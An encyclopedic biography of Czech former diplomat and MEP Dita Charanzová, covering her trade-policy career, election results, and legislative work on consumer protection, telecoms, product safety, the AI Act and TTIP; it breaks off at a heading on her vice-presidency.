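# Dita Charanzová: Czech diplomat, Member and Vice-President of the European Parliament

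## Education, Czech diplomacy and the 2014 election

Dita Charanzová (born in Prague on 30 April 1975) is a Czech former diplomat who sat in the European Parliament from July 2014 to July 2024 and was one of its vice-presidents from July 2019. According to Covington, the law firm she later joined as a senior adviser in Brussels, her main subjects in Parliament were digital policy, consumer protection, the internal market and international trade. She won her seat on the list of ANO 2011, the political movement of the Czech businessman Andrej Babiš, and broke with it in 2023. Before she first stood for election, she had spent several years working on trade policy as an official and had chaired a committee of national governments in Brussels.

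The Parliament makes EU law jointly with the Council, where ministers of the national governments meet. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The Parliament and the Council each work out a position, their negotiators settle the differences, and the law passes if both approve the same text.

Each EU country elects its Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) for five years by a form of proportional representation. The Czech Republic votes as a single constituency, which had 21 seats in 2014, and only parties, movements and coalitions can submit lists of candidates. Someone who belongs to no party can still stand on a party's list, which is how Charanzová entered the Parliament.

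Once there, MEPs sit by political group and not by country. A group is an alliance of MEPs from several countries who negotiate and usually vote together. ANO's members joined the liberal group, ALDE, which took the name Renew Europe in 2019. (The ALDE Party, a Europe-wide liberal party with almost the same name, is a separate organisation.)

MEPs do most of the detailed work on laws in committees, and Charanzová's main one was the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). For each proposal, the committee picks a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the Parliament's position and leads its negotiations with the Council. The other political groups each appoint a shadow rapporteur to negotiate the text on their behalf. The rapporteur has more influence over the final wording, though a shadow rapporteur whose group holds the deciding votes can also shape much of it. Each group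 also has a coordinator, who leads its work in the committee and helps decide which MEP handles which proposal. Charanzová later held this post in IMCO. The Council of Europe's *World Forum for Democracy 2023* (2023) calls it "ranking member", a term from the US Congress.

### Education and early work

Charanzová studied at the University of Economics in Prague and at the Diplomatic School in Madrid, the Spanish foreign ministry's training college. She received her doctorate in 2001. EU Monitor's *(Dita) Charanzová* places it at the university's Faculty of International Relations, while Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Dita Charanzová* names the Jan Masaryk Centre of International Studies, which is part of that faculty.

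EU Monitor also lists two publications. One, which it gives the English title *Commodity Strategy of the European Union: the global and domestic challenges*, is about how the EU secures the metals, minerals and other materials that its industry needs. The word translated as "commodity" is *surovinové* in the original Czech title, which means "raw-material". The other publication is a study of Salvador de Madariaga for a Czech series on great Europeans. Madariaga (1886–1978), a Spanish diplomat and writer, worked for the League of Nations, helped to found the College of Europe in Bruges and became the first president of the Liberal International.

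She first worked on European matters in 2000 and 2001, on an EU project to reform the Czech civil service. The country was then negotiating to join the EU, which it did in 2004. According to AMO, a foreign-policy think tank in Prague, she worked on the project while still a student and joined the Czech diplomatic service after her time in Madrid.

Sources disagree on how long Charanzová was in the diplomatic service. Covington and AMO both give eight years, including four at the Permanent Representation of the Czech Republic to the EU. EU Monitor puts her in the service from 2001 to 2008 and at the Representation from 2008 to 2012, about eleven years in total. Both accounts can be right only if she took a few years out. Otherwise, the eight years ended around 2009 if they began in 2001, or began around 2004 if they ended in 2012. An official staff directory places her at the Representation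 during the Czech presidency in the first half of 2009, which fits every version. More biographies give eight years, but that is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, since short biographies of politicians tend to copy one another.

She also managed the television studio of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe in Strasbourg. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation that has more members than the EU and plays no part in making EU law. Its Assembly is made up of members of national parliaments. *The Russian embargo shows the need of a new EU trade policy*, a 2014 interview with her in The New European, places this job before her election but gives no years.

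### Trade policy and the 2009 presidency

A permanent representation is in effect a country's embassy to the EU. Its diplomats sit in the committees and working parties that prepare ministers' decisions, where most of the bargaining between governments takes place. Charanzová led the Czech Representation's team for trade and development policy. EU Monitor's wording could be misread to mean that she headed the whole Representation. *Kdo je kdo* (2009), the staff directory of the Czech Presidency of the Council of the EU, shows that Ambassador Milena Vicenová headed it in 2009.

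Covington and The New European both say she chaired the Council's Trade Policy Committee during the Czech presidency, though the committee did not yet have that name. The directory lists her under "133 Committee – Full Members and Deputies", named after the old treaty's article on trade. The Treaty of Lisbon renumbered the articles when it came into force in December 2009, and the committee's name changed. An older Council list kept by EU Monitor places the Article 133 Committee fourth among the permanent committees, and EU Monitor's *List of Council preparatory bodies* places the Trade Policy Committee in the same position.

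The Commission negotiates trade agreements for all EU countries, on instructions from the Council. The committee exists so that national governments can follow the talks and object before it is too late. EU Monitor's *Trade Policy Committee (TPC)* describes its job as advising and assisting the Commission in these negotiations, and lists three areas of work: World Trade Organization matters, trade relations with particular countries, and new EU trade laws that the Council has to examine. The full members meet once a month and their deputies once a week. Separate expert groups cover narrower subjects such as services.

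The Council of the European Union's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026) illustrates the deputies' usual work. For their meeting of 2 July 2026, it lists WTO reform, a coming G20 meeting on trade and investment, and a round of free-trade talks with Thailand that had ended the week before.

The Czechs held the chair because they held the rotating presidency, under which each member state runs most of the Council's meetings for six months. A chair prepares the agenda, leads the discussion and looks for wording that the other governments can accept. At the rate EU Monitor describes, the deputies would have met about two dozen times between January and June 2009, and the full members about six times. The presidency also hosts the full members for an informal meeting in its own country. *Implementation of EU trade and investment agreements discussed at the informal meeting* (2015),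 by the Latvian Presidency of the Council of the EU, describes this custom in its report on a meeting in Riga.

The job carried more weight in one respect in 2009 than it would a year later, because before the Lisbon treaty the Parliament had little formal power over trade policy and its resolutions on the aims of a negotiation were not binding. Since then most trade agreements have needed the Parliament's consent. Charanzová thus learned trade policy on the governments' side, just before the Parliament, which she later joined, gained more power over it.

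Those six months fell during the financial crisis, when many governments were tempted to protect their own industries. The presidency's official report, *Výsledky českého předsednictví v Radě EU* (2009), opens its trade chapter with Czech efforts against protectionism, which included helping to start the monitoring of protectionist measures at the WTO and a similar exercise inside the EU. At a summit in Prague on 6 May, the EU and Canada announced the start of negotiations on a comprehensive economic agreement, later called CETA. Talks on a free-trade agreement with South Korea moved forward, as did those with the Andean countries and Central America. The member states also broadly agreed to make the EU's trade-defence investigations (into dumped imports, for instance) more transparent, and a long discussion about export credits ended with repayment periods of up to 18 years for renewable-energy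 and nuclear equipment.

This is a government's account of its own success, and its trade chapter credits the presidency as a whole without naming officials. The Commission negotiated with Canada and South Korea, and political leaders made the major decisions. The committee kept the 27 member governments and the Commission aligned during the talks. Charanzová should not be personally credited with the Canada negotiations, but her work let her follow them more closely than all but a few new MEPs had.

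### The 2014 election

ANO was a young movement when she stood for it. Its name is short for "Action of Dissatisfied Citizens" in Czech and also means "yes". Babiš had built it on anger at corruption and the established parties. It came second in its first national election, in October 2013, and by the spring of 2014 Babiš was deputy prime minister.

When The New European asked Charanzová why she had gone into politics, she replied that ANO was completely different from other parties, wanted to change how the country was run and how public money was spent, and had attracted experts and successful people from many fields. The programme she described was domestic, and she mentioned Europe only as the field she knew best and in which she could be useful.

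Charanzová thought that Czechs had become rather Eurosceptic and partly blamed earlier politicians. Above all, she wanted to help people at home understand the EU through concrete examples. She said that some problems were better solved nationally, but that a fully working internal market needed decisions at EU level.

ANO's MEPs joined the liberal group in the Parliament, and all four voted for Jean-Claude Juncker's new Commission. According to Institut Delors (2018), the Social Democrats, TOP 09 and the Christian Democrats also voted for it, the Communists and the Free Citizens (Svobodní) voted against, and the Civic Democrats split. The Parliament's largest groups backed the Commission, so ANO's vote is only modest evidence of pro-EU conviction. Still, it put ANO with the Czech parties that were comfortable in the EU, and Charanzová, a former EU diplomat, had no reason to feel out of place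 there.

ANO put Pavel Telička first on its list. He had led the Czech accession negotiations and had briefly been a European Commissioner. Petr Ježek was second and Charanzová, who belonged to no party, was third. A poll by Data Collect (2014), taken more than ten days before the vote, put ANO first with 20.1%, ahead of the alliance of TOP 09 and the Mayors with 14.2%.

The Czech Republic voted on 23 and 24 May, and the result was much closer. ANO won 244,501 votes (16.13%), 2,754 more than the TOP 09 alliance, which won 241,747. Turnout was about 18%, down from 28.22% in 2009. ANO came first but did worse than in the previous year's national election, according to Romea.cz's *Czech EP elections won by ANO, TOP 09, SocDems, Romani parties failed* (2014).

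*Příklad rozdělení mandátů ve volbách do Evropského parlamentu* (2019), on the official Czech election site volby.cz, uses the 2014 figures to explain how seats are allocated. Lists with less than 5% of the valid votes are excluded, which left seven. Under the d'Hondt method, officials then divide each remaining list's votes by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and give one seat for each of the 21 highest results. ANO's first four results were 244,501, 122,250.50, 81,500.34 and 61,125.25, and each earned a seat. Its fifth, 48,900.20, was the highest result that didn't earn a seat, just below the 50,264 that gave the Christian Democrats the last one. With about 6,800 more votes, and everyone else's unchanged, ANO would have had five MEPs. The TOP 09 alliance and the Social Democrats also won four seats each.

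A Czech voter in a European election can give preferential votes to up to two candidates on the chosen list. Candidates whose preferential votes reach 5% of the list's total move to the front, ordered by how many they received. For ANO, this threshold was 12,226 votes. Any remaining seats go to the other candidates in the list's printed order.

| Place on ANO's list | Candidate | Preferential votes | Share of ANO's vote | Outcome |
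|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pavel Telička | 50,784 | 20.77% | First seat |
| 2 | Petr Ježek | 5,301 | 2.16% | Second seat |
| 3 | Dita Charanzová | 8,356 | 3.41% | Third seat |
| 4 | Martina Dlabajová | 4,789 | 1.95% | Fourth seat |
| 7 | Naděžda Šišková | 4,875 | 1.99% | No seat |

Only Telička won enough preferential votes to move up the list, and he was already first. Charanzová received the second-highest number, over 3,000 more than Ježek, but took her seat after him because he was higher on the list. Šišková, who was seventh on the list, received 86 more preferential votes than Dlabajová but did not win a seat. The 3.41% is a share of ANO's votes, not of all votes in the country.

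Preference votes changed the order of candidates on other lists. Michaela Šojdrová overtook Pavel Svoboda by 474 votes to finish first on the Christian Democrats' list. Jaromír Štětina, fifth on the TOP 09 list, moved up to take its third seat, which left the fourth-placed candidate, Bořivoj Šarapatka, without one. The threshold for moving up depends on the size of the list's vote. Charanzová's 8,356 preference votes were 3,870 short of it on ANO's list, but would have been enough on four of the other six lists that won seats, including the Communists', where the threshold was 8,324.

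Charanzová owed her first seat to her place on ANO's list. She won a respectable personal vote for a newcomer, but would have been elected without any preference votes. Her term began on 1 July 2014, and she joined the committees on Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and International Trade.

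## Consumer protection, digital law and the AI Act

Charanzová did most of her lawmaking in IMCO, the internal-market and consumer committee. It handles product rules, consumer rights and, because so much shopping has moved online, much of EU digital law. By May 2019 she was one of its vice-chairs, and in her second term she was also Renew Europe's coordinator there.

The post also brought plenty of routine work. Parltrack, a website that compiles the Parliament's records, lists her shadow opinions from April 2020 to September 2023 in *17 Shadow opinions of Dita CHARANZOVÁ*. (An opinion is one committee's advice to the committee in charge of a law.) The subjects include several EU budgets, asbestos, health data and car emissions. She was still taking on new files in her last months in the Parliament. In a *Declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest* from January 2024, she stated that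 she was shadow rapporteur on out-of-court consumer disputes, and a second declaration that month added package travel.

### Her role in each law

Short biographies of Charanzová mention a "significant role" in several laws, a phrase that covers jobs of quite different weight.

| Law | Adopted | Her formal role | Who led for the Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Accessibility Directive | 2016 | Rapporteur | Charanzová |
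| European Electronic Communications Code | 2018 | Rapporteur for IMCO's opinion | Pilar del Castillo |
| Motor Insurance Directive | 2021 | Rapporteur | Charanzová |
| Digital Services Act | 2022 | Shadow rapporteur for Renew Europe | Christel Schaldemose |
| General Product Safety Regulation | 2023 | Rapporteur | Charanzová |
| AI Act | 2024 | None | Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache |

Parltrack's *2 Reports of Dita CHARANZOVÁ* lists only her reports on motor insurance and product safety. The Web Accessibility Directive is missing because she handled it at second reading, when a committee tables a "recommendation" rather than a "report". Parliament had voted on its first position under another rapporteur before the 2014 election, and she took over for the negotiations with the governments. The directive requires public bodies to make their websites and apps usable for people with disabilities,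 such as those who rely on software that reads a page aloud.

Her motor insurance report dates from January 2019, near the end of her first term. The directive passed almost three years later. It protects accident victims whose insurer goes bankrupt and stops insurers from treating a driver's claims record less favourably because it comes from another EU country.

The Digital Services Act sets out what online platforms must do about illegal content, advertising and the systems that recommend posts. Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, was the rapporteur, and Charanzová negotiated for the liberals. In July 2020, months before the Commission proposed the act, Charanzová was already shadow rapporteur for an IMCO opinion on the fundamental-rights questions it would raise.

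### Cheaper calls and emergency alerts

The Electronic Communications Code is a 500-page overhaul of EU telecoms law. The industry committee was in charge of it, with the Spanish conservative Pilar del Castillo as rapporteur. Charanzová drafted IMCO's 158-page opinion, whose Romanian version is the European Parliament's *Aviz al Comisiei pentru piața internă și protecția consumatorilor* (2017). IMCO was an associated committee, which gave her more power than drafting an ordinary opinion would have. A lead committee can ignore ordinary opinions, but it has to accept an associated committee's amendments without a vote where they concern matters that belong to the associated committee alone.

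The price cap dealt with a gap in the roaming rules. Since June 2017, EU residents travelling in another EU country had paid their home rates for calls and texts, but the rules did not cover calls from home to another country. An Austrian tourist in Prague could phone Vienna at the Austrian domestic rate, while a Czech in Prague might pay a steep surcharge for the same call.

In October 2017 the industry committee wanted operators to justify any extra fee, with guidelines from BEREC, the body of national telecoms regulators, according to the European Parliament's *Cheaper phone calls to other EU countries*. The June 2018 deal with the governments was stricter, capping prices before VAT at 19 cents a minute for calls and 6 cents for a text message. The caps took effect on 15 May 2019. Renew Europe's *Cheaper phone calls among EU countries, a reality from tomorrow* (2019) quotes Charanzová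 as "proud" of the result.

Several people could be credited with the cap. In the EPP Group's *New telecoms rules*, del Castillo announces it. A Council of the EU document places the cap in Article 5a of an older regulation on internet access, not in the Code. The amendment that put it there came from a companion law on BEREC, for which another Czech MEP, Evžen Tošenovský, was rapporteur. Consumer organisations commended Charanzová for getting the cap into EU law. Her committee, IMCO, was responsible for consumer rights in the package, so its opinion was the natural route for the demand, but the figures were agreed in talks with the governments.

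The legislators set the cap to expire on 14 May 2024 so that they could see whether consumers still needed it. *128. Mobilregulierungsdialog GIA Intra EU Calls*, a presentation by the Austrian regulator RTR, describes the Parliament's later proposal to abolish the surcharges. The 2024 law extended the caps and scheduled the surcharges' abolition for 2029, subject to conditions.

The other measure is "reverse 112", named after the EU's emergency number, in which the authorities send a warning to every mobile phone in a threatened area. One way to do this is cell broadcast, in which phone masts transmit a message to all handsets in range without needing their numbers. The Code gave member states until June 2022 to start sending their warnings to phones this way or by an equally effective method.

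In an interview with EENA, the European Emergency Number Association, on the day IMCO voted, Charanzová argued for the emergency provisions by saying that the technology already existed and countries were simply not using it. Here too a colleague has a claim to credit, since the EPP Group's account of reverse 112 features its own IMCO negotiator, Lambert van Nistelrooij. But in 2019 EENA gave Charanzová an award for introducing the mandatory system into EU law. EENA campaigns for better emergency services, so it is hardly neutral about the measure, but it followed the negotiations closely and had no party-political reason to prefer her to van Nistelrooij.

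### The General Product Safety Regulation

Her influence is easiest to establish on this law. The old rules were in a directive from 2001, when few Europeans ordered goods directly from a factory on another continent. The Commission proposed a replacement in June 2021. As rapporteur, Charanzová had to find wording acceptable to the six shadow rapporteurs listed in the European Parliamentary Research Service's (2021) briefing on the proposal.

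IMCO backed Charanzová's report on general product safety by 41 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs adopt ‘Charanzová’ report on general product safety in digital age*. Negotiators reached a deal with the Council in November 2022, and the full Parliament approved the regulation on 30 March 2023 by 569 votes to 13, with no abstentions, according to the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *MEPs approve revamped EU product safety rules*. The regulation has applied since 13 December 2024.

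The hardest problem was products sent directly to consumers from outside the EU. If a Chinese seller posted a dangerous toy to a Czech family, European authorities often had nobody within reach to hold responsible. Now such a product must have a responsible person based in the EU. The marketplace that hosts the offer must register with Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products, and name a contact point. It must remove a dangerous offer within two working days of an authority's order, and deal with a safety notice from a member of the public within three. The regulation does not treat the marketplace itself as the importer.

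The deal also changed recalls. Renew Europe (2022) explained that buyers would be notified directly by email and offered a choice of at least two remedies out of repair, replacement and refund. Under the old system, a recall could amount to a poster in a shop, which online customers would not see.

For connected products, the main change is in what counts as a safety risk. Manufacturers must consider whether someone could hack a product and make it dangerous, for example by switching on a heater remotely. The assessment also covers functions that learn or change after the sale and the effects of linked products on one another. A company that substantially alters a product through software can become subject to the manufacturer's duties. Some of these rules cover AI in household goods, and they became law a year before the Parliament passed the AI Act.

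Charanzová's case for the regulation was mostly about imports. In a statement published by Martens-Preiss (2023), in *Single Market*, she said that half of the dangerous products found in the EU came from China, and that consumers should be able to buy from anywhere and still know that a product was safe. S&D Group's *Safety of products in the EU guaranteed through S&D efforts* instead stresses the contribution of the Social Democrats' negotiator, René Repasi. The 569 votes in favour are consistent with both accounts, though Charanzová led the drafting.

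### AI before the AI Act

She first dealt with AI in 2016, when she drafted IMCO's opinion on the Legal Affairs Committee's planned resolution on the law of robotics. IMCO adopted it by 35 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. Much of the opinion, whose German version is the European Parliament's *Stellungnahme des Ausschusses für Binnenmarkt und Verbraucherschutz* (2016), resembles trade policy. It proposes that a robot tested and certified in one member state should need no second approval in another, and that Europe should make technical standards for robotics and AI a priority. It warns that separate national laws on self-driving cars could hold the industry back and calls for common EU rules, but it also cautions against over-regulation.

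The opinion also covers protections for people, including privacy by design, human dignity in care, and the right of people with robotic prostheses to repairs and software updates. It mentions the large economic benefits of machine learning and its difficulties with discrimination, due process and decisions that people cannot understand. Because a committee adopted the text, some lines may not be hers.

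In 2021 she was the liberals' shadow rapporteur for a trade committee opinion on AI and consumers. Parltrack's *Activities of Dita CHARANZOVÁ related to 2020/2216(INI)* includes an amendment calling for "urgent steps to close the gap with the US and China".

### Her amendments to the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI mainly according to how it is used. It bans a few practices, imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and leaves most others unregulated or subject only to transparency rules. IMCO shared the work on the Act with the Civil Liberties Committee. Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, were the joint rapporteurs, and the German liberal Svenja Hahn was Renew's shadow rapporteur in IMCO. Charanzová had no formal role in the negotiations, although as coordinator she was responsible for Renew's work in IMCO.

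Parltrack's *Activities of Dita CHARANZOVÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 25 amendments she signed to the AI Act, all from June 2022. MEPs often sign amendments in groups, and two of these offer different versions of the same paragraph on manipulative AI. One would have covered techniques intended to distort behaviour, while the other would also have covered systems that merely had that effect. The list is therefore only a rough guide to her views.

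Most of her amendments to the AI Act favoured lighter regulation. They called for more attention to small firms and start-ups, more "sandboxes" (supervised settings in which companies can test new systems), an exemption for scientific research, and requirements without "undue regulatory burdens". The final Act exempts AI built solely for research. As two of her amendments had asked, its facial-recognition rules also exclude systems that only verify a person's identity, such as those that unlock phones.

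Her amendment on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, was less successful. She argued that these systems have no "intended purpose" until someone adapts them for one. The original developer would have had to meet only the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to pass on the necessary information. The company that adapted the system would have had to meet the other requirements. This was a reasonable approach for a law based on how AI is used, and she proposed it five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By June 2023 the Parliament wanted specific duties for developers of large models, and the final Act has a chapter on these models, with additional testing and incident reporting for the most powerful.

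Another amendment she signed supports end-to-end encryption and the protection of private content from "any kind of general or targeted surveillance", whether by companies or the state. It is in slight tension with her support a year later for facial recognition in the street, but doesn't contradict it, because the amendment applies only to online communication. It shows that she, or at least the group she signed with, was willing to put privacy ahead of police access in some cases.

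### The dispute over facial recognition

On 13 June 2023, the day before the Parliament voted on its negotiating position, Charanzová spoke for about a minute in the plenary debate. "I do not think AI is a risk, but a chance," she said, according to the European Parliament's transcript, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023). She called AI a tool and argued that being able to hit her finger with a hammer was no reason to ban hammers and stop building houses. She accepted the need for guidelines but thought "banning innovation" went too far.

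Nobody was proposing to ban AI itself, which weakens the hammer comparison. The text banned particular uses, and the disputed one was real-time facial recognition in public places, where software compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted or missing people. On this she was more specific, telling CNN Prima News that privacy and security were in conflict and that the police needed the technology for child abductions and terrorist threats. She also supported the law's broader aims, saying it would make developers feel responsible for what they create and give consumers more trust in AI.

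This put her close to the conservative EPP, which had tabled an amendment allowing exceptions for missing children, terrorism and serious crime. Jeroen Lenaers, one of its speakers, argued that speed matters because 76% of the abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. That is a strong reason to search quickly, but the figure doesn't measure how often a camera would find the child.

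The Czech Pirates wanted no exceptions. Their MEP Marcel Kolaja, who had drafted the culture committee's opinion on the Act, asked colleagues to picture the worst politician in their own country with a remote control for such a system. He had made the same point earlier in *Russia demonstrates how AI can be abused*, which described how the Russian authorities used facial recognition to detect protesters. On this view, a safeguard that depends on a decent government is of little use once the government changes and the cameras are already installed.

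Patrick Breyer of the German Pirate Party objected to the exceptions themselves. He said courts are always looking for thousands of people, so there would always be a legal reason to keep the system running. He also claimed that up to 99% of its alerts pointed to the wrong person. Even a system that wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand can produce a rate that high. If it scans 100,000 faces to find one wanted man, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for one correct alert. Charanzová did not address either objection in her remarks. Someone who shares her view could reply that officers can check an alert before acting on it, and that a court can limit a search to one person, place and day.

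Many in her own group sided with the Pirates on this. Hahn, speaking for Renew, said that biometric surveillance of public spaces had no place in the EU, and Karen Melchior and Barry Andrews also opposed it. On 14 June the Parliament rejected the EPP's exceptions, as The European Conservative's *Biometric surveillance ban upheld as EU Parliament adopts AI Act* reports. It adopted its position, which included a full ban on real-time use of such surveillance, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

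The governments then got much of what the EPP had wanted. The final Act keeps the ban for police but, in the words of a European Commission summary, "with limited exceptions". These allow police to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in a list of serious crimes. Police need approval from a court or an independent authority, which in urgent cases can follow within 24 hours. The exceptions cover both of Charanzová's examples, and the one for suspects goes beyond them. On this point the law ended up closer to her view than to Parliament's position, but the pressure came from the national governments, and there is no sign that she caused the change.

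Kolaja thought the result legalised the tool that the Act should have outlawed, though he liked other parts, including the rules he had negotiated for software that watches students during online exams. The Pirates announced that they would vote against the Act in Patrick Breyer's *Pirates*, published on the day of the final vote in March 2024. Hahn was also critical, objecting that police could run facial recognition on recorded footage without a court's approval, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*.

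Charanzová's speech and interview are evidence of her views, but they do not show how she voted on the EPP's exceptions in 2023 or on the final law in 2024. The individual votes are public, for example in HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Charanzová is not known to have commented on risks from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of it, during her time in Parliament or in 2025 and 2026. Others raised such risks in the same debate. The German Green Alexandra Geese cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at 10%, and Andrews repeated Geoffrey Hinton's warning of an existential threat. Charanzová's comparison of AI with electricity, cars and aeroplanes suggests that she saw it as another useful and somewhat dangerous technology, but a one-minute speech about a different dispute is too little evidence to establish her view of these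 risks.

### Awards and rankings

Charanzová won an MEP Award in 2016, 2020 and 2023 for work on the internal market, consumer protection and human rights. The Parliament Magazine, a Brussels publication, runs the awards. MEPs choose the winners from a shortlist, so the awards are a fair sign of her standing among colleagues. In 2016 she was also on the New Europe 100, a list of innovators from central and eastern Europe.

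Politico, relying on its journalists' judgement, named her among the most influential MEPs in 2017, and among the women who shape Brussels in 2017, 2018 and 2020. In 2023 EU Matrix, a Brussels research company, ranked her sixth out of 705 MEPs, using a scoring system that includes the offices they hold and the laws they work on. She was bound to score well, because she was then a vice-president of the Parliament and a group coordinator, and had just seen the product safety law through.

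## Trade, Latin America and the vice-presidency

Charanzová was also a substitute member of the International Trade Committee in her first term. A substitute can speak and propose amendments, but votes only when a full member from the same political group is absent. She had more influence on trade through IMCO, where she was a full member and drafted the committee's advice on the largest trade negotiation of the time.

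### The proposed agreement with the United States

The EU and the US began negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) in July 2013. Most tariffs between them were already low, so supporters hoped to gain more from aligning rules than from cutting tariffs. A manufacturer might have to test the same product twice because each side had its own procedure. Critics feared that aligning the rules would weaken European standards. Many also objected to investor-state dispute settlement, in which a foreign company can seek compensation from a government before a special tribunal instead of a national court.

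The Parliament did not take part in the TTIP talks, but the agreement would have needed its consent, so the Commission had reason to heed the recommendations MEPs drew up in 2015. The trade committee, chaired by the German Social Democrat Bernd Lange, wrote the main text, and thirteen other committees sent opinions. Charanzová drafted IMCO's opinion. According to a meeting report on the Austrian Parliament's website, she disliked the trade committee's timetable and wanted IMCO to continue discussing TTIP after adopting its opinion.

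The opinion, which the European Parliament (2015) published with the main report, suggests detailed knowledge of trade policy. It calls for European firms to have access to US public contracts at every level of government, and for a free US helpdesk to explain customs duties and regulations to small exporters. It also calls for the US to accept manufacturers' own declarations that their products meet the rules, where EU law allows this. According to the opinion, recognising as many equivalent car-safety rules as possible would be one of the most important things the agreement could achieve, provided that the level of protection did not fall.

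Another request was to raise the value below which goods enter free of customs duty, which would have made small transatlantic orders cheaper. Her later product safety law dealt with the dangerous goods that small parcels can contain.

IMCO adopted the opinion on 24 March 2015 by only 20 votes to 18, with 1 abstention. The industry committee adopted its opinion on TTIP the same day by 49 votes to 14, so a wide majority was possible on at least some aspects of the agreement.

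In a statement published by WWCA, Daniel Dalton, the British Conservative who negotiated for his group in IMCO, presented the vote as a victory for an agreement that "protects investors". The adopted opinion has no clause on investor protection. It supports his claim only in that IMCO, unlike the Legal Affairs Committee, did not ask for investor protection to be left out.

Parltrack's *88 Amendments of Dita CHARANZOVÁ related to 2014/2228(INI)* shows Charanzová's own wishes more clearly. It covers changes to both her draft opinion and Lange's text. On investment, she wanted to mention the Commission's plan to modernise the system while respecting national courts, which suggests that she preferred reform to abolition. In her own draft, she moved the most ambitious request, an end to work permits for skilled professionals, from TTIP to separate talks, and IMCO kept that change.

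Some of the changes she proposed to Lange's text appear in the trade committee's final version. It includes, word for word, her line about exports and investment creating jobs without government spending, and omits a reference she had wanted to delete to the Parliament's 2014 resolution on surveillance by the US National Security Agency. She also wanted the text to describe the secretive image of the talks as "a false perspective", but the committee kept the criticism that limited transparency had weakened democratic control. On the economics, the committee accepted her statement that earlier trade agreements had brought significant benefits, but added that TTIP's effects were difficult to assess. Other MEPs may have signed or proposed the same changes, so she may not have secured them alone.

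The full Parliament adopted its recommendations on 8 July 2015 by 436 votes to 241, with 32 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the European Commission on the negotiations* (2015). According to Institut Delors, the Czech MEPs who opposed continuing the talks were the Communists, the Free Citizens and one Social Democrat, Jan Keller. ANO's members supported the talks.

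The agreement was never concluded. Negotiations stopped after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2016, and in April 2019 the Council declared the negotiating instructions obsolete. The deal the EU and the US reached at Turnberry, in Scotland, in July 2025 was mainly about tariffs. LaPresse (2026) reports that the trade committee, still chaired by Lange, backed it in March 2026 by 29 votes to 9, with 1 abstention.

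Charanzová also drafted IMCO's opinion on the EU's general trade strategy. The European Parliament's *Amendments 1* (2016) lists the 97 amendments that members proposed to it. The first was her own and welcomed the Commission's "Trade for all" plan.

### Mexico and Venezuela

Charanzová supported closer ties with Mexico, whose trade agreement with the EU, the Global Agreement, dates from 2000. The two sides began negotiating a modern version in 2016. They announced an agreement in principle in 2018, but did not conclude the negotiations until 17 January 2025, six months after she left the Parliament.

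The EU and Mexico signed two agreements on 22 May 2026. The full agreement covers politics, cooperation, trade and investment, and every EU country must ratify it. The interim agreement contains the trade rules, which can take effect sooner because the EU can approve them without national ratification. It removes most of the remaining customs duties and opens more services and public contracts to foreign firms.

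MEPs approved the interim text on 8 July by 474 votes to 131, with 60 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *EU-Mexico Interim Agreement on Trade* (2026). Xinhua's *EU gives final approval to modernized EU-Mexico trade agreement* (2026) reports that the Council completed the EU's side of the process six days later and expected Mexico to ratify after the summer. The policy she had supported largely succeeded, but it happened too late and involved too many other people for the agreement to count as her achievement.

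The Sakharov Prize is the Parliament's annual award for defenders of human rights and freedom of thought. In 2015 the conservative EPP group nominated Venezuela's political prisoners and its opposition coalition, the Mesa de la Unidad Democrática. Two liberals, Charanzová and the Spanish MEP Fernando Maura, joined the nomination, according to Agence Europe's *Badawi, Venezuelan opposition and Nemtsov finalists* (2015). Their own group had another candidate, the murdered Russian politician Boris Nemtsov.

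According to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015), Venezuela then held 78 political prisoners, most of them in inhumane conditions. The best known was Leopoldo López, whom a court had sentenced to 13 years and 9 months in a seriously flawed trial. The EPP could have made the nomination without any liberals, but Charanzová and Maura added support from outside the conservative group.

The coalition reached the final three, but the prize went to Raif Badawi, a Saudi blogger sentenced to ten years in prison and 1,000 lashes. The Venezuelan opposition won two years later. The whole ALDE group had by then joined the EPP in proposing it, according to the EPP Group's *Sakharov Prize 2017* (2017). Charanzová had backed the cause before her group did, although there is no evidence that she persuaded it to follow. Mass protests and a deepening crisis in Venezuela had also made the case more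 pressing by 2017.

She had nominated the coalition, but Caracas Chronicles' *A Sign of Awareness* (2017) pointed out that the prize went to the National Assembly and the political prisoners. The Parliament's president and the leaders of its groups made the choice, which Agence Europe's *Award of 2017 prize to Venezuelan 'democratic' opposition divides European Parliament* (2017) describes as divisive. The award gave the opposition recognition and €50,000, but no political power. Nicolás Maduro was still president when Charanzová left the Parliament in 2024.

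### The 2019 European election

Charanzová led ANO's list in May 2019, again without belonging to the movement. Pavel Telička, who had led the list in 2014, had left ANO after falling out with Babiš. He and Petr Ježek, second on that list, ran for a new party, Hlas, which won no seats. Of the four MEPs elected for ANO in 2014, only Charanzová and Martina Dlabajová ran for ANO again.

ANO came first with 21.18% of the vote and increased its seats from four to six. Charanzová won 53,924 preferential votes, more than six times her 2014 total and about 10.7% of ANO's vote. That share was well over the threshold for moving up the list, which she already headed.

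Telička had received slightly fewer preferential votes in 2014, but his share of ANO's vote was almost twice hers because the party's total was less than half as large then. Candidates in first place on a list also get publicity and votes from people who simply mark the first name. Her result shows that she had become much better known, but not how many people would have followed her to another party.

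### Election as Vice-President

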